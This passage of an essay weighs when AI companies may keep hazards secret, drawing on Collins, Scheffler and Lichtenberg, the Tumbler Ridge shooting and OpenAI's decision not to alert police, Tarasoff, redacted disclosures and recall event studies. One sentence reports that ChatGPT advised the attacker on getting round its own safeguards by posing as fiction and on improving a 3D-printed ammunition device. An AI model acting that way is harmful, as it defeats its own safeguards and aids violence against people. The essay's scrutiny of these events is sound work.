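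Congress was considering stronger rules in December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it included independent audits and timely reports of serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

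If a regulator found hazards before release, a developer and its rivals would each have to deal with their own. A careful company would then lose less of its lead by being honest. To have this effect, a law would have to require testing as well as disclosure, and even a strict American law wouldn't bind every foreign rival.

### Companies that oppose disclosure rules

A company that campaigns against a disclosure rule helps create the disadvantage the rule would have removed, so it can't cite that disadvantage as an excuse for silence. If the example company had lobbied against a workable rule, $450 million of its competitive loss would no longer count, and only the $150 million it would have lost even under the rule would remain.

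The company might reply that the rule would have failed even if it hadn't lobbied against it. Finley considers a similar reply from two swimmers who don't help, leaving a third to save three children instead of two. Each of the two says that the third would have had to save three anyway, because the other wasn't going to help. Finley answers with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of voting, which holds that everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decides it. In the same way, each company that lobbies against a rule contributes to its defeat.

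It does matter what the company opposed and why. A bill might require companies to publish enough detail for criminals to copy an attack, or set fees that only the largest companies could afford. OpenAI acknowledges that frontier AI companies largely set their own rules at present, but has warned against federal rules that weaken competition or entrench incumbents. Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty. A company can hold such views without wanting its rivals to hide hazards. It can show this by proposing a rule it would accept and, in the meantime, warning people about the hazards that rule would cover.

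A company that has campaigned for a good rule can fairly count the full $600 million as a cost, but it can't wait for the rule to pass before it warns anyone. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and in the meantime the company in the example can expect a patient to die every two days.

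## When the cost of a warning falls on outsiders

A company can also defend its silence by arguing that a warning would hurt people who have no stake in the company. If it tells the police about a user, officers may turn up at the home of someone harmless. If it tells the public about a flaw, criminals may learn to exploit that flaw. The company can't call these harms a sacrifice, since it doesn't bear them, but they can justify silence better than any loss of its own.

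### Why outsiders' losses work differently

In *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, Collins counts only losses to the rescuer and the person rescued when she asks whether a rescue costs too much. She reasons that only the victim would be wronged if the rescuer did nothing, and that even a consequentialist needs a rule of thumb simpler than adding up effects on the whole world. She considers everyone else at a later stage, because a rescue that passes this test is a duty only "in the absence of defeaters", meaning reasons strong enough to override it. Serious harm to a bystander is an obvious example.

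Suppose water utilities abroad run the same software as the hospitals, and a public notice from the example company would lead attackers to those utilities. The notice would save 50 patients, but an expected 60 people would die from contaminated water. The company shouldn't publish the notice, even if publishing it wouldn't harm the company at all.

People admire a rescuer who chooses to bear a heavy loss, but she can't make that choice for a stranger. So a warning would be optional if its cost to the company were excessive, but wrong, at least in that form, if its cost to outsiders were. The company doesn't need a prerogative of its own to raise this second objection, because the people who drink the water have lives of their own. Collins's 2020 paper also counts the private losses of shareholders and staff as third-party costs, but shareholders and staff chose their connection with the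 company and hope to profit from it.

Fewer than 50 deaths abroad might be enough to rule out the notice. Many philosophers think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, which would make the company answerable for the water deaths in a way that it isn't for the hospital deaths. That difference seems small here, because in both places attackers would do the killing and would use the company's model.

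### Recipient-relative and ideal-relative costs

Collins calls harm to the person rescued, such as the drowning child's concussion, a recipient-relative sacrifice. The example company's figure of 50 deaths already subtracts such harm. The warning might prevent 58 deaths and cause 8, of which 5 occur because it alerts some attackers and 3 because hospitals switch off the software and treat some patients late. Nobody knows in advance which patients will be among the 8, so the warning still improves every patient's chances. The company could also reduce the deaths from late treatment by telling hospitals exactly which component to disconnect.

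An ideal-relative sacrifice is the loss of a better rescue that somebody else would have carried out. If I wade into a pond in expensive high heels to save a drowning child when you were about to go in wearing cheap gumboots, my rescue has replaced a cheaper one. If I also give the child a concussion that you wouldn't have, my rescue is worse for the child too. Collins thinks such losses weaken a duty without cancelling it, and they explain why a whole crowd shouldn't jump in at once.

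Suppose an AI company knows of a flaw in hospital software, and the software's maker has a repair ready that it will send to every hospital tomorrow. If the AI company publishes the flaw today, attackers will have a day to exploit it before any hospital has the repair. The company would do better to wait a day, or to offer the maker its help.

But a better rescue matters only if somebody will carry it out. Collins imagines that Ash has broken his leg and that his callous housemate Brandy won't take him to hospital. Their neighbour Cara is less well placed to help than Brandy, but she has a strong duty to take him because Brandy won't. An AI company therefore has to find out whether the software maker or a government agency will warn the hospitals, and can't stay silent merely because one of them ought to.

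### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed an education assistant, five pupils and herself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), 27 other people were injured.

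OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months earlier, over conversations that described gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some recommended telling the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account without telling anyone outside the company. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

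At the time, OpenAI told the police about a user only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to tell them in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers hadn't found credible and imminent planning that met this threshold, and that the company tries to catch signs of violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use its products responsibly. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the victims' law firm, Edelson PC, cites another reason OpenAI gave *The Globe and Mail*, which was that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person if the company referred users too often.

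Both reasons concern harm to users, so neither depends on any burden a report would have placed on OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account.

OpenAI probably began changing its criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary said it had started refining them with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria already covered the account, OpenAI could have reported it in time by checking the accounts it had recently closed. The company agreed to review past cases only in March, after the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold for warnings has reason to review the cases in which it decided not to warn.

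Sam Altman apologised in an open letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". When the letter appeared, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats, and OpenAI's new criteria were voluntary.

### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a US court in April 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had found a credible and imminent threat (The Star, *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman*, 2026). In September, people who were at the school during the shooting filed 30 more complaints. These allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overrode the recommendation to call the police, and that OpenAI's executives put the company's public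 image ahead of public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Lehane had no part in the decision, that the investigators don't report to him, and that public relations played no role. No court has decided who is right. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026: *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

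If the allegation is true, OpenAI's leaders were protecting the company from embarrassment, which harms the company, not its users. That alone wouldn't show that they should have called the police, since people sometimes make a defensible decision for a bad reason. But it would be a good reason to distrust their estimate of how much a call would harm users.

Privacy came up again when British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the company wouldn't give the province the attacker's conversations. OpenAI then asked the court to keep them sealed, citing the province's privacy law among other grounds. The judge rejected this request on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that in more than a month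 nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, and that the province itself opposed sealing the conversations. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages such as tactical advice on making weapons.

The ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have called the police in 2025, because the user was still alive then and hadn't hurt anyone. But it illustrates a general weakness of excuses based on other people's interests. A company that says it is staying silent for someone else's sake should be able to say who that person is, and should preferably ask them.

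Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the shooting. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab points out that the police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health, and had seized guns there but later returned them to their lawful owner. He thinks the professionals closest to her knew much more about the danger than OpenAI did. Even if the police were better placed to act, that wouldn't make OpenAI's duty weak, because a report wouldn't have displaced anything they were doing. The police knew about the guns and the mental health crises and OpenAI knew about the conversations, but nobody knew about all three.

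### The Tarasoff duty

British Columbia's complaint relies on a duty that California courts first imposed on therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

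Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty applies once a therapist has determined, or should have determined, that the patient is dangerous to a reasonably identifiable person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it, and 4 that do neither.

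Lior argues that a duty to warn should be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because the companies have much weaker confidentiality obligations. Sharma (2026) says in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

An AI company may also be more involved than a therapist. Poddar's therapist had only listened to him, but *Mother Jones* reported this autumn that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on getting round its own safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction, and on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If this is accurate, OpenAI's product was helping the person the company decided not to report, which gave the company more reason to act than a listener would have.

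### The privacy objection

The best argument against extending the duty concerns users who would never hurt anyone. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels and video games, and they vent about people they hate. Diab says that an AI company sees only fragments of language and doesn't know the user's criminal history or access to weapons, which professionals consider when they assess a threat. Even trained therapists find violence hard to predict. If companies had to report threats or face lawsuits, they would probably report far too many.

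To see how large this harm might be, suppose that reviewers at an AI company look at 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and that 20 of these belong to people who will attack someone:

| Threshold for telling the police | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Harmless users among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Loose | 2,000 | 15 | 1,985 |

The loose threshold catches 10 more attackers and exposes 1,790 more harmless people to the police, or 179 for each attacker. Collins says that a rescuer should consider the total sacrifice her policy of helping requires, because small sacrifices add up. The same seems true of harm to outsiders. A report about one troubling account does little damage, but a company can't report it without reporting all the accounts that look like it.

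Still, a frightening visit from the police is far less bad than a death. If the small losses of many shareholders don't add up to one large complaint, it's hard to see why the small frights of 179 users should. The objection is stronger when the harm to an individual is serious, and some police visits do go badly wrong. Diab warns that if people come to believe a chatbot may report them, some will stop using it to think through violent or painful feelings, including people whom those conversations would have calmed.

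Geist adds in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a reporting duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that similar rules might then spread to email and text messages. Lior worries that a company that must report what it knows may instead decide to monitor less, although she thinks courts would probably reject such deliberate ignorance.

These objections are much weaker when a company has already found an account and people have read its conversations, as happened at OpenAI. Reporting that account requires no new surveillance. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a duty limited to cases like this, where a system has flagged a user and human reviewers have looked at the conversations.

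Diab also mentions a danger to potential victims. Police time is limited, so investigating an ambiguous chat takes hours away from better leads. This is an ideal-relative cost, because the warning displaces more useful police work. It is a reason to send fewer and better reports, with the relevant passages attached, but not to stop reporting.

### Two findings that companies published in part

A company can warn of a hazard while limiting what it discloses and to whom. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat,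 that the weaknesses didn't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and that both companies would move to those standards by mid-2027.

Full publication could have hurt almost anyone who uses the internet, since criminals might have used the methods before banks and governments replaced the weak algorithms. But people who run computer systems can switch to a safer standard without knowing how an attack works, so the companies could leave out the dangerous part and keep much of the warning's value. Outsiders also didn't have to rely entirely on the companies' word. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

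Even this limited statement may have cost some outsiders money. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) reports that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. Part of that fall may reflect a risk that existed before anyone announced it. But people who don't know which algorithms are weak have to guess, so leaving out the names can cause needless losses as well as prevent attacks.

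The second example is harder to judge. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

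Publishing the evidence would harm outsiders if it sped up progress elsewhere and that made a catastrophe more likely. But it would also help Anthropic's rivals catch up, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove the evidence whether or not publishing it was dangerous. Anthropic had much less to gain commercially from hiding the cryptographic methods, and OpenAI already had its own.

The redactions also took away more of what readers needed. A bank can replace a weak algorithm without seeing the attack, but a legislator who wants to know whether AI research is speeding up needs evidence, and Anthropic removed the most informative evidence. Readers got METR's estimate and learned that much of the support for it was missing. This is far better than silence, but readers must rely on METR's judgment.

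How much an outside evaluator protects the public depends on what it checks. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, and METR's review covered the redactions in the public version. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about another Anthropic report, METR says it didn't assess whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. An evaluator that sees everything can tell the public whether a company's conclusion is sound, but it can tell them whether the secrecy is justified only if it examines that too.

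### Testing for a narrower warning

Harm to outsiders doesn't excuse a company's silence if the company could avoid that harm by saying less or telling fewer people, and still protect those at risk.

| Hazard | Harm from full publication | Narrower warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that lets attackers disable hospital software | More attackers learn about it | Tell hospitals' security staff first and the public later |
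| User who may be planning violence | Strangers read private conversations | Send the relevant passages to the police |
| Weak cryptography | Criminals learn how to break it | Tell governments first, then urge everyone to switch without giving the method |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Other developers copy the techniques | Show an evaluator or regulator the evidence and publish its conclusions |

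In the example with the water utilities, the public notice would save 50 patients and kill 60 people abroad. Suppose the company instead phones the hospitals' security staff. It reaches fewer hospitals and saves only 40 patients, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that word leaks to attackers and leads to the 60 deaths. The expected harm to outsiders falls to 6 deaths. The company can cite only those 6 as a reason for silence, and they are far too few to justify it. It can reduce the expected deaths further by phoning the water utilities as well.

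The narrowest warning isn't always enough. Poddar's therapist warned the campus police but not Tarasoff, and that didn't protect her. A regulator might likewise file a report about the hospital software without telling any hospital. Collins's neighbour Cara would have no excuse if she told Brandy about the broken leg and went home. A company that warns only an official body should therefore ask what the body will do, check that it has acted, and be ready to warn the people in danger itself.

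There are several narrower ways to warn about users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes notices to parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. The notices contain only what the parents need to keep the teenager safe, not access to the conversations. Diab discusses having companies report to an independent agency, much as Canada's banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency. The agency's trained staff would sort the reports before any reached the police. He objects that this would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. That is a serious objection to making companies search for threats, but again it gives them no reason to ignore a threat they have already found.

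Geist wants companies to publish their thresholds for reporting users to the police and the total number of reports they make each year. Publishing these would not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would reveal nothing about any individual user, so a company can't cite its users' privacy as a reason to refuse. If OpenAI had published its threshold before June 2025, people outside the company could have told OpenAI that the threshold was too high.

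Occasionally no narrower warning will work. If hospitals had no defence against an attack, and any hint of it would let criminals work out the rest, the company might have to say nothing until a repair existed. The harm to outsiders would excuse silence only until then. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. At one death every two days, 45 patients would die in that time, so the company should give the software maker everything it needs to finish the repair sooner.

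## How much cost excuses silence, once it counts

The example company can cite $900 million of its $2 billion loss as a cost of warning the hospitals, but that doesn't settle whether $900 million is too much to pay to prevent 50 deaths. The limit could be a fixed ceiling, an amount above which the company never has to warn anyone, or a proportional ceiling, which rises with the good the warning would do.

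### Fixed and proportional ceilings

Suppose a fixed ceiling excuses a company from giving any warning that costs more than $1 billion. A warning that costs $1.2 billion would then be excused whether it would prevent 5 deaths or 5,000. Below the ceiling, the rule doesn't settle whether a company should spend $900 million to spare one person a sprained ankle. Anyone who wants a fixed ceiling therefore also needs a way to weigh the cost of a warning against the harm it would prevent.

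York (2024) argues in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* that the acceptable cost always depends on the reasons for bearing it. York imagines a village whose residents take turns keeping watch at night. Whoever sees attackers must blow a horn, although the sound will draw the attackers to her and may get her killed. She must blow it because she agreed to the arrangement, benefits from it on other nights, and would be letting many people die if she hid. In another case, only one worker can find the switch that will stop a nuclear plant from exploding and killing millions. York thinks he must go in even though he will probably die. A company that alone knows about a hazard is in a position like the worker's, and if it has publicly promised to report hazards, it is also rather like the villager on watch.

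Some sacrifices might still be so terrible that no duty could require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that perhaps nobody can have a duty to be tortured to death, however many lives it would save. York replies that a captured French Resistance fighter must not deliver false information that will kill many people, even if the Nazis torture and kill him for refusing. Whichever view is right, nothing comparable can happen to a company, and even bankruptcy matters mainly because of its effects on people.

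On a compromise view, the required ratio of benefit to cost increases with the size of the sacrifice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, you must put up with a headache if the benefit to others is at least five times the cost to you, but you need not lose your legs unless the benefit is at least twenty or thirty times the cost. For a company, losing 1 percent of its value is much closer to the headache than to the loss of legs.

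### Scheffler's formula

The best-known proportional rule comes from Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. It lets a person decline the act with the best outcome if

shortfall in overall good ≤ M × cost to that person of doing the best act

where M is a fixed number. If giving up $10 would bring other people $60 worth of benefits, refusing makes the world $50 worse off. That is five times the cost, so the person may refuse if M is at least 5.

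Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, called Scheffler's wording garbled and restated the rule in terms of what others lose. Scheffler later restated it that way too. In the example, others lose $60, which is six times the person's own cost. The loss to others is always the shortfall plus that cost, so a multiplier of 5 on the shortfall is the same as a multiplier of 6 on the loss to others. Scheffler offered the formula as a rough sketch of the weighing people already do, and didn't think morality was this exact.

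When M is zero, the person must always do what is best overall. Berkey and Collins in effect set M at zero for companies, since they think a company has no prerogative. Anyone who thinks companies deserve the same protection as people would set it above zero.

### 50 lives at the government's price

Using the formula requires measuring deaths and dollars on the same scale. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. The Department of Transportation's 2025 guidance puts it at $13.7 million. At that value, 10 million patients who shared the risk of 50 deaths would each pay about $68.50 to remove it, or $685 million in total.

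The company's $2 billion loss is almost three times $685 million, and even the $900 million it can fairly cite is larger. On this comparison, silence is the better outcome, so the company doesn't need a prerogative to excuse it.

But Scheffler's rule compares the act a person prefers with every better alternative, not only with the best one. Suppose the company could phone the hospitals' security staff instead of publishing a notice, and that this would save 40 patients and cost it $300 million. Those 40 lives are valued at $548 million. A company without a prerogative would then have to make the calls, even if every dollar it loses counts as a loss to the world. It would not also have to publish the notice, since that would cost another $1.7 billion and save 10 more people.

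### Removing transfers

Much of the $2 billion the company loses is a transfer, meaning that somebody else receives it. A customer who leaves may pay a rival instead, and damages go to the families of patients who died. The US government instructs agencies doing cost-benefit analysis to count transfers as neither costs nor benefits, so it is a mistake to compare the government's value of a life with the company's whole loss.

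The real losses might look like this:

| Loss to the company | Amount | Part that others receive | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $400 million | $350 million | $50 million |
| Smaller lead over rivals | $600 million | $450 million | $150 million |
| Legal liability | $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $400 million |

The real loss in the legal row has two parts, each worth $100 million. The first is the time that lawyers and expert witnesses spend on the claims and could have spent on something else. The second is the new legal exposure that the company creates by speaking, such as damages to a supplier whose secrets it reveals. That money goes to somebody, but it makes up for harm that the warning itself caused. Compensation to the families is different, because the attacks that harmed them have already happened.

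The warning now costs the world $400 million and saves lives worth $685 million, so it is better than silence by $285 million. The exact split doesn't matter much, because the warning remains better as long as the real loss is below $685 million, about a third of what the company loses.

A company without a prerogative must therefore give the warning, but one with even a small prerogative might not have to. Once transfers are removed, the shortfall from staying silent is only $285 million. Money that goes to rivals is still a loss to the company, even though it is no loss to the world, and if the company counts $900 million as its own cost, an M of about one third is enough to excuse silence. This makes the dispute over whether companies have prerogatives much more important than it first appears.

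### Taking shareholders one at a time

If the company's losses matter only because they affect people, and people's small losses don't add up to one large complaint, it makes more sense to compare one person's loss with another's. At $13.7 million a life, M would have to be almost 137,000 to let someone with 100 shares put a $100 loss ahead of a patient's death.

But next to one patient's risk of death, which is worth only $68.50, the shareholder's $100 is the larger amount.

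| Comparison | Loss from warning | Loss from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole loss against 50 lives | $2 billion | $685 million | Silence |
| Real losses against 50 lives | $400 million | $685 million | Warning |
| One shareholder against one patient who dies | $100 | $13.7 million | Warning |
| One shareholder against one patient's risk | $100 | $68.50 | Silence |

The facts are the same in every row. The first two rows differ on whether money that reaches the families and rivals is lost, and the last two differ on whether a patient's complaint is about dying or about being at risk.

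The first row is the worst guide, because it leaves out everyone who gains from the warning except the patients whose lives it saves. The last row also favors the company too much. The $68.50 is what a patient would pay to remove the risk, but nobody has asked the patients whether they would accept the risk for that price, and people usually demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it.

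Comparing dollars also exaggerates the losses of the rich. The warning costs a founder who owns a tenth of the example company $200 million, which is more than the government's value for 14 lives. But the founder's fortune falls only from $20 billion to $19.8 billion, which makes the founder's life hardly any worse. A fair comparison between two people has to consider how much worse each life would go, and by that measure no shareholder who loses 1 percent of an investment is harmed nearly as much as a patient who dies. That seems a better reason to reject the shareholders' complaint than any calculation in dollars.

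### Whoever created the danger

Scheffler's formula also ignores where the danger came from. Kagan objects that it would therefore permit murder. He says most of us believe we wouldn't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. At $13.7 million a life, M must be at least 1,369 to allow this. But the same M would let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula depends only on the size of each loss. One remedy is to add separate rules against doing harm.

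Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, uses a similar pair of cases. Most people would agree that a cost of $10,000 lessens Emma's responsibility to help the homeless. But if James will lose $10,000 unless he kills his uncle, his duty not to kill is no weaker. She also thinks that someone who has pushed a child into a pond, even by accident, has more reason to rescue the child than a bystander has.

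How much more is harder to settle. Barry and Øverland think the difference is large, but Lichtenberg points out that an extra reason isn't necessarily a strong one, and that it may not add much if a bystander's reason is already very strong.

The difference could decide the example company's case, if companies have a prerogative at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how a stronger duty narrows a prerogative. Suppose you may refuse to give up $1 unless strangers would gain more than $10. If your duty to your child is five times as strong, you may refuse only if your child would gain no more than $2. Suppose creating a danger also makes a duty five times as strong. The warning would give other people $1.6 billion in transfers and $685 million in lives saved, about 2.5 times the $900 million it would cost the company. A bystander could refuse to bear that cost because the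 gain is less than ten times the loss, but a company that built the model could not, because the gain is more than twice the loss.

Even someone who created a danger does not have to avert it at any cost. Lichtenberg argues that duties not to harm people can be just as demanding as duties to help them. Duties not to harm seem easy to fulfil when the harms are murder and robbery. But people also contribute to harm by driving, flying, and buying clothes from sweatshops, and avoiding all of this would mean giving up a great deal. She concludes that if cost matters for one kind of duty, it should matter for the other.

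Her evidence includes the Hand test, a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It makes someone liable for an accident only if

burden of adequate precautions < probability of harm × size of harm

The expected harm here is the $685 million. If the burden of warning is the company's whole $2 billion, silence isn't even careless. But Hand's case concerned a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, and the burden was keeping an attendant there. This suggests that a burden is what a precaution uses up, not the old debts it reveals. On that reading, the burden is much nearer to $400 million, and the company has to warn.

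### A developer who was not at fault

A developer may object that it did nothing wrong. Suppose two companies test their models equally well, but one model has a flaw that no test at the time could have found. It seems unfair for its developer to bear far more than the other company merely because it was unlucky.

Luck does matter in Lichtenberg's example of the accidental push, and she notes that people often feel guilty for harm they caused without any fault. Another reason applies when the danger comes from a business. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the patients neither built the model nor earned anything from it. The company chose to sell something whose dangers nobody fully understood, and it keeps the profits when no flaw turns up. The objection would be stronger coming from a university laboratory that gave its model away for research.

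Being blameless could still excuse the company's silence in slightly more cases, which would matter when the numbers are close. If it raised the required ratio of others' benefit to the company's cost from two to three, the example company could once again refuse to warn, because the benefit is only 2.5 times its cost.

However, a company is blameless only until it learns of the flaw. If it then keeps selling the model without a warning, it knowingly adds to the danger. The example company lost this defence a year ago, when managers ignored their engineer's report.

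### Repeated warnings

A company may be able to afford one warning but not dozens. Suppose the example company finds a hazard like this one every three months, and each warning costs it 1 percent of its remaining value. If it doesn't grow in the meantime, it will have lost half its value after 69 warnings, or a little over 17 years, and those warnings will have prevented 3,450 deaths.

Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, describes the same problem for people. So many people are in desperate need that even if you only had to save a life when the cost to you was trivial, doing so repeatedly would take over your own life. He argues that letting you give your own interests extra weight doesn't help, as long as the cost of each rescue is still small enough to make it a duty. Requiring only rescues that do, say, ten times as much good as they cost doesn't help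 either, because if each rescue meets that ratio, so does the whole series.

A cap on a person's total sacrifice would solve this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who had reached the cap could then refuse to spend $1 to save a drowning child. A company could also abuse a cap by using it up on warnings about minor faults before a serious one arose. A better solution is to gradually raise the benefit needed to justify demanding another sacrifice as past sacrifices add up, while never excusing anyone from a rescue that requires almost no sacrifice. The adjustment can also work in reverse, giving a company that wrongly kept quiet about earlier hazards less of an excuse this time.

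It isn't obvious that companies should get this relief at all. Cullity says many people find the demand unreasonable because a morality we can accept must leave room for a full life, with friendships and pursuits of one's own. A company has no such life. Its staff do, but it can hire more people so that the work of issuing warnings doesn't crowd out their lives.

The company also differs from someone who keeps walking past ponds, because the hazards come from its own models. If a man's boat keeps knocking children into the water, his many rescues don't entitle him to leave the next child there. He should repair the boat or stop sailing it. A company that has to give 69 serious warnings can test its models longer before it sells them.

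A smaller cost can excuse silence about very small risks, even when the company creates them. Cullity points out that car exhaust and crowded streets greatly restrict the lives of a few especially sensitive people. Each restriction on everyone else to protect them would be minor, but all of them together would be intolerable. A frontier model may have thousands of tiny faults, and a separate alarm for each would exhaust the hospitals as well as the company. But the company can list them all in one document, so the burden of warning doesn't grow in proportion to the number of faults.

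Past sacrifices provide a better excuse when the hazards are in other people's products. Suppose the company's models find 10,000 security flaws a year in software it didn't write, and confirming and reporting each one costs $5,000. Reporting them all would cost $50 million a year, so the company could reasonably set a budget and start with the worst flaws. But if the budget had run out and the next flaw could kill 50 people, the company would still have to spend another $5,000 to report it.

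## What warnings have cost companies in practice

The example company's losses are invented, but a real company that cites the cost of a warning has to predict it. It can base its prediction on other industries, where companies have been announcing for decades that their products are dangerous, and economists have tracked what happened to their shares. In most of the estimates below, the average fall is about 1 percent or less, and some researchers find no reliable fall at all. The example company's $2 billion loss, 1 percent of its value, is towards the high end of that range.

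### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's movement after an announcement with the movement that the market as a whole would lead one to expect. The researcher first works out how the share usually behaves, often from several months of earlier prices. Suppose the example company's shares normally move one and a half times as much as the market. On the day it warns the hospitals, the market falls 1 percent and its shares fall 3 percent. The market accounts for a fall of 1.5 percent, and the rest is the abnormal return:

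abnormal return = actual return − expected return

An abnormal return of −1.5 percent is a loss of $3 billion for a company worth $200 billion. Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react.

The price change after a single announcement means little, since a share can easily move 2 percent in a day for no obvious reason. Averaging over 100 announcements reduces this noise to about 0.2 percent, which is small enough to detect a 0.6 percent loss. But noise builds up from day to day. Over ten days it reaches about 0.6 percent even in that average, so a 0.6 percent loss could go undetected. Event studies are therefore much better at measuring the first reaction than at showing whether the shares later recovered.

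Estimates based on the fall in a company's share price after an announcement usually overstate the cost that could excuse silence, because the fall includes losses and debts that existed before the announcement. They can understate it if investors expected the announcement.

### Car and drug recalls

The classic study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), examined 116 major recalls by the three largest American carmakers between 1967 and 1981, and a smaller number of drug recalls. In both industries, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing the cars or destroying the drugs. In major car recalls, the company's value fell by nearly seven times the direct cost, according to *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988). Investors presumably also expected lost sales and lawsuits.

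Jarrell and Peltzman found that when a company recalled a product, its rivals' shares fell too. If the same happens in AI, a warning makes customers warier of the whole industry, and the company that gives it loses fewer customers to rivals than it fears.

Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls. After correcting problems in the data, they found little evidence that recalls had significantly reduced the value of either the company or its rivals. The original finding about cars depended heavily on which recalls one includes and how one dates them. They didn't re-examine the drug recalls, so their paper doesn't challenge that part of the original result.

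Marcus and Bromiley ran a test in the same year on 119 major recalls by four American carmakers in four periods between 1967 and 1983. The carmakers' shares fell by an average of 0.72 percent, relative to their usual movement, over the day before *The Wall Street Journal* reported a recall and the day of the report. On the fifth and sixth trading days afterwards they gained 0.89 percent, and by the eighth day the loss had almost gone. Marcus and Bromiley concluded that the stock market can't be relied on to deter carmakers from selling defective cars. However, the recovery depends on the period measured, because in their figures the shares fell again over the next two days and most of the loss returned. They admit that the rebound may have been chance.

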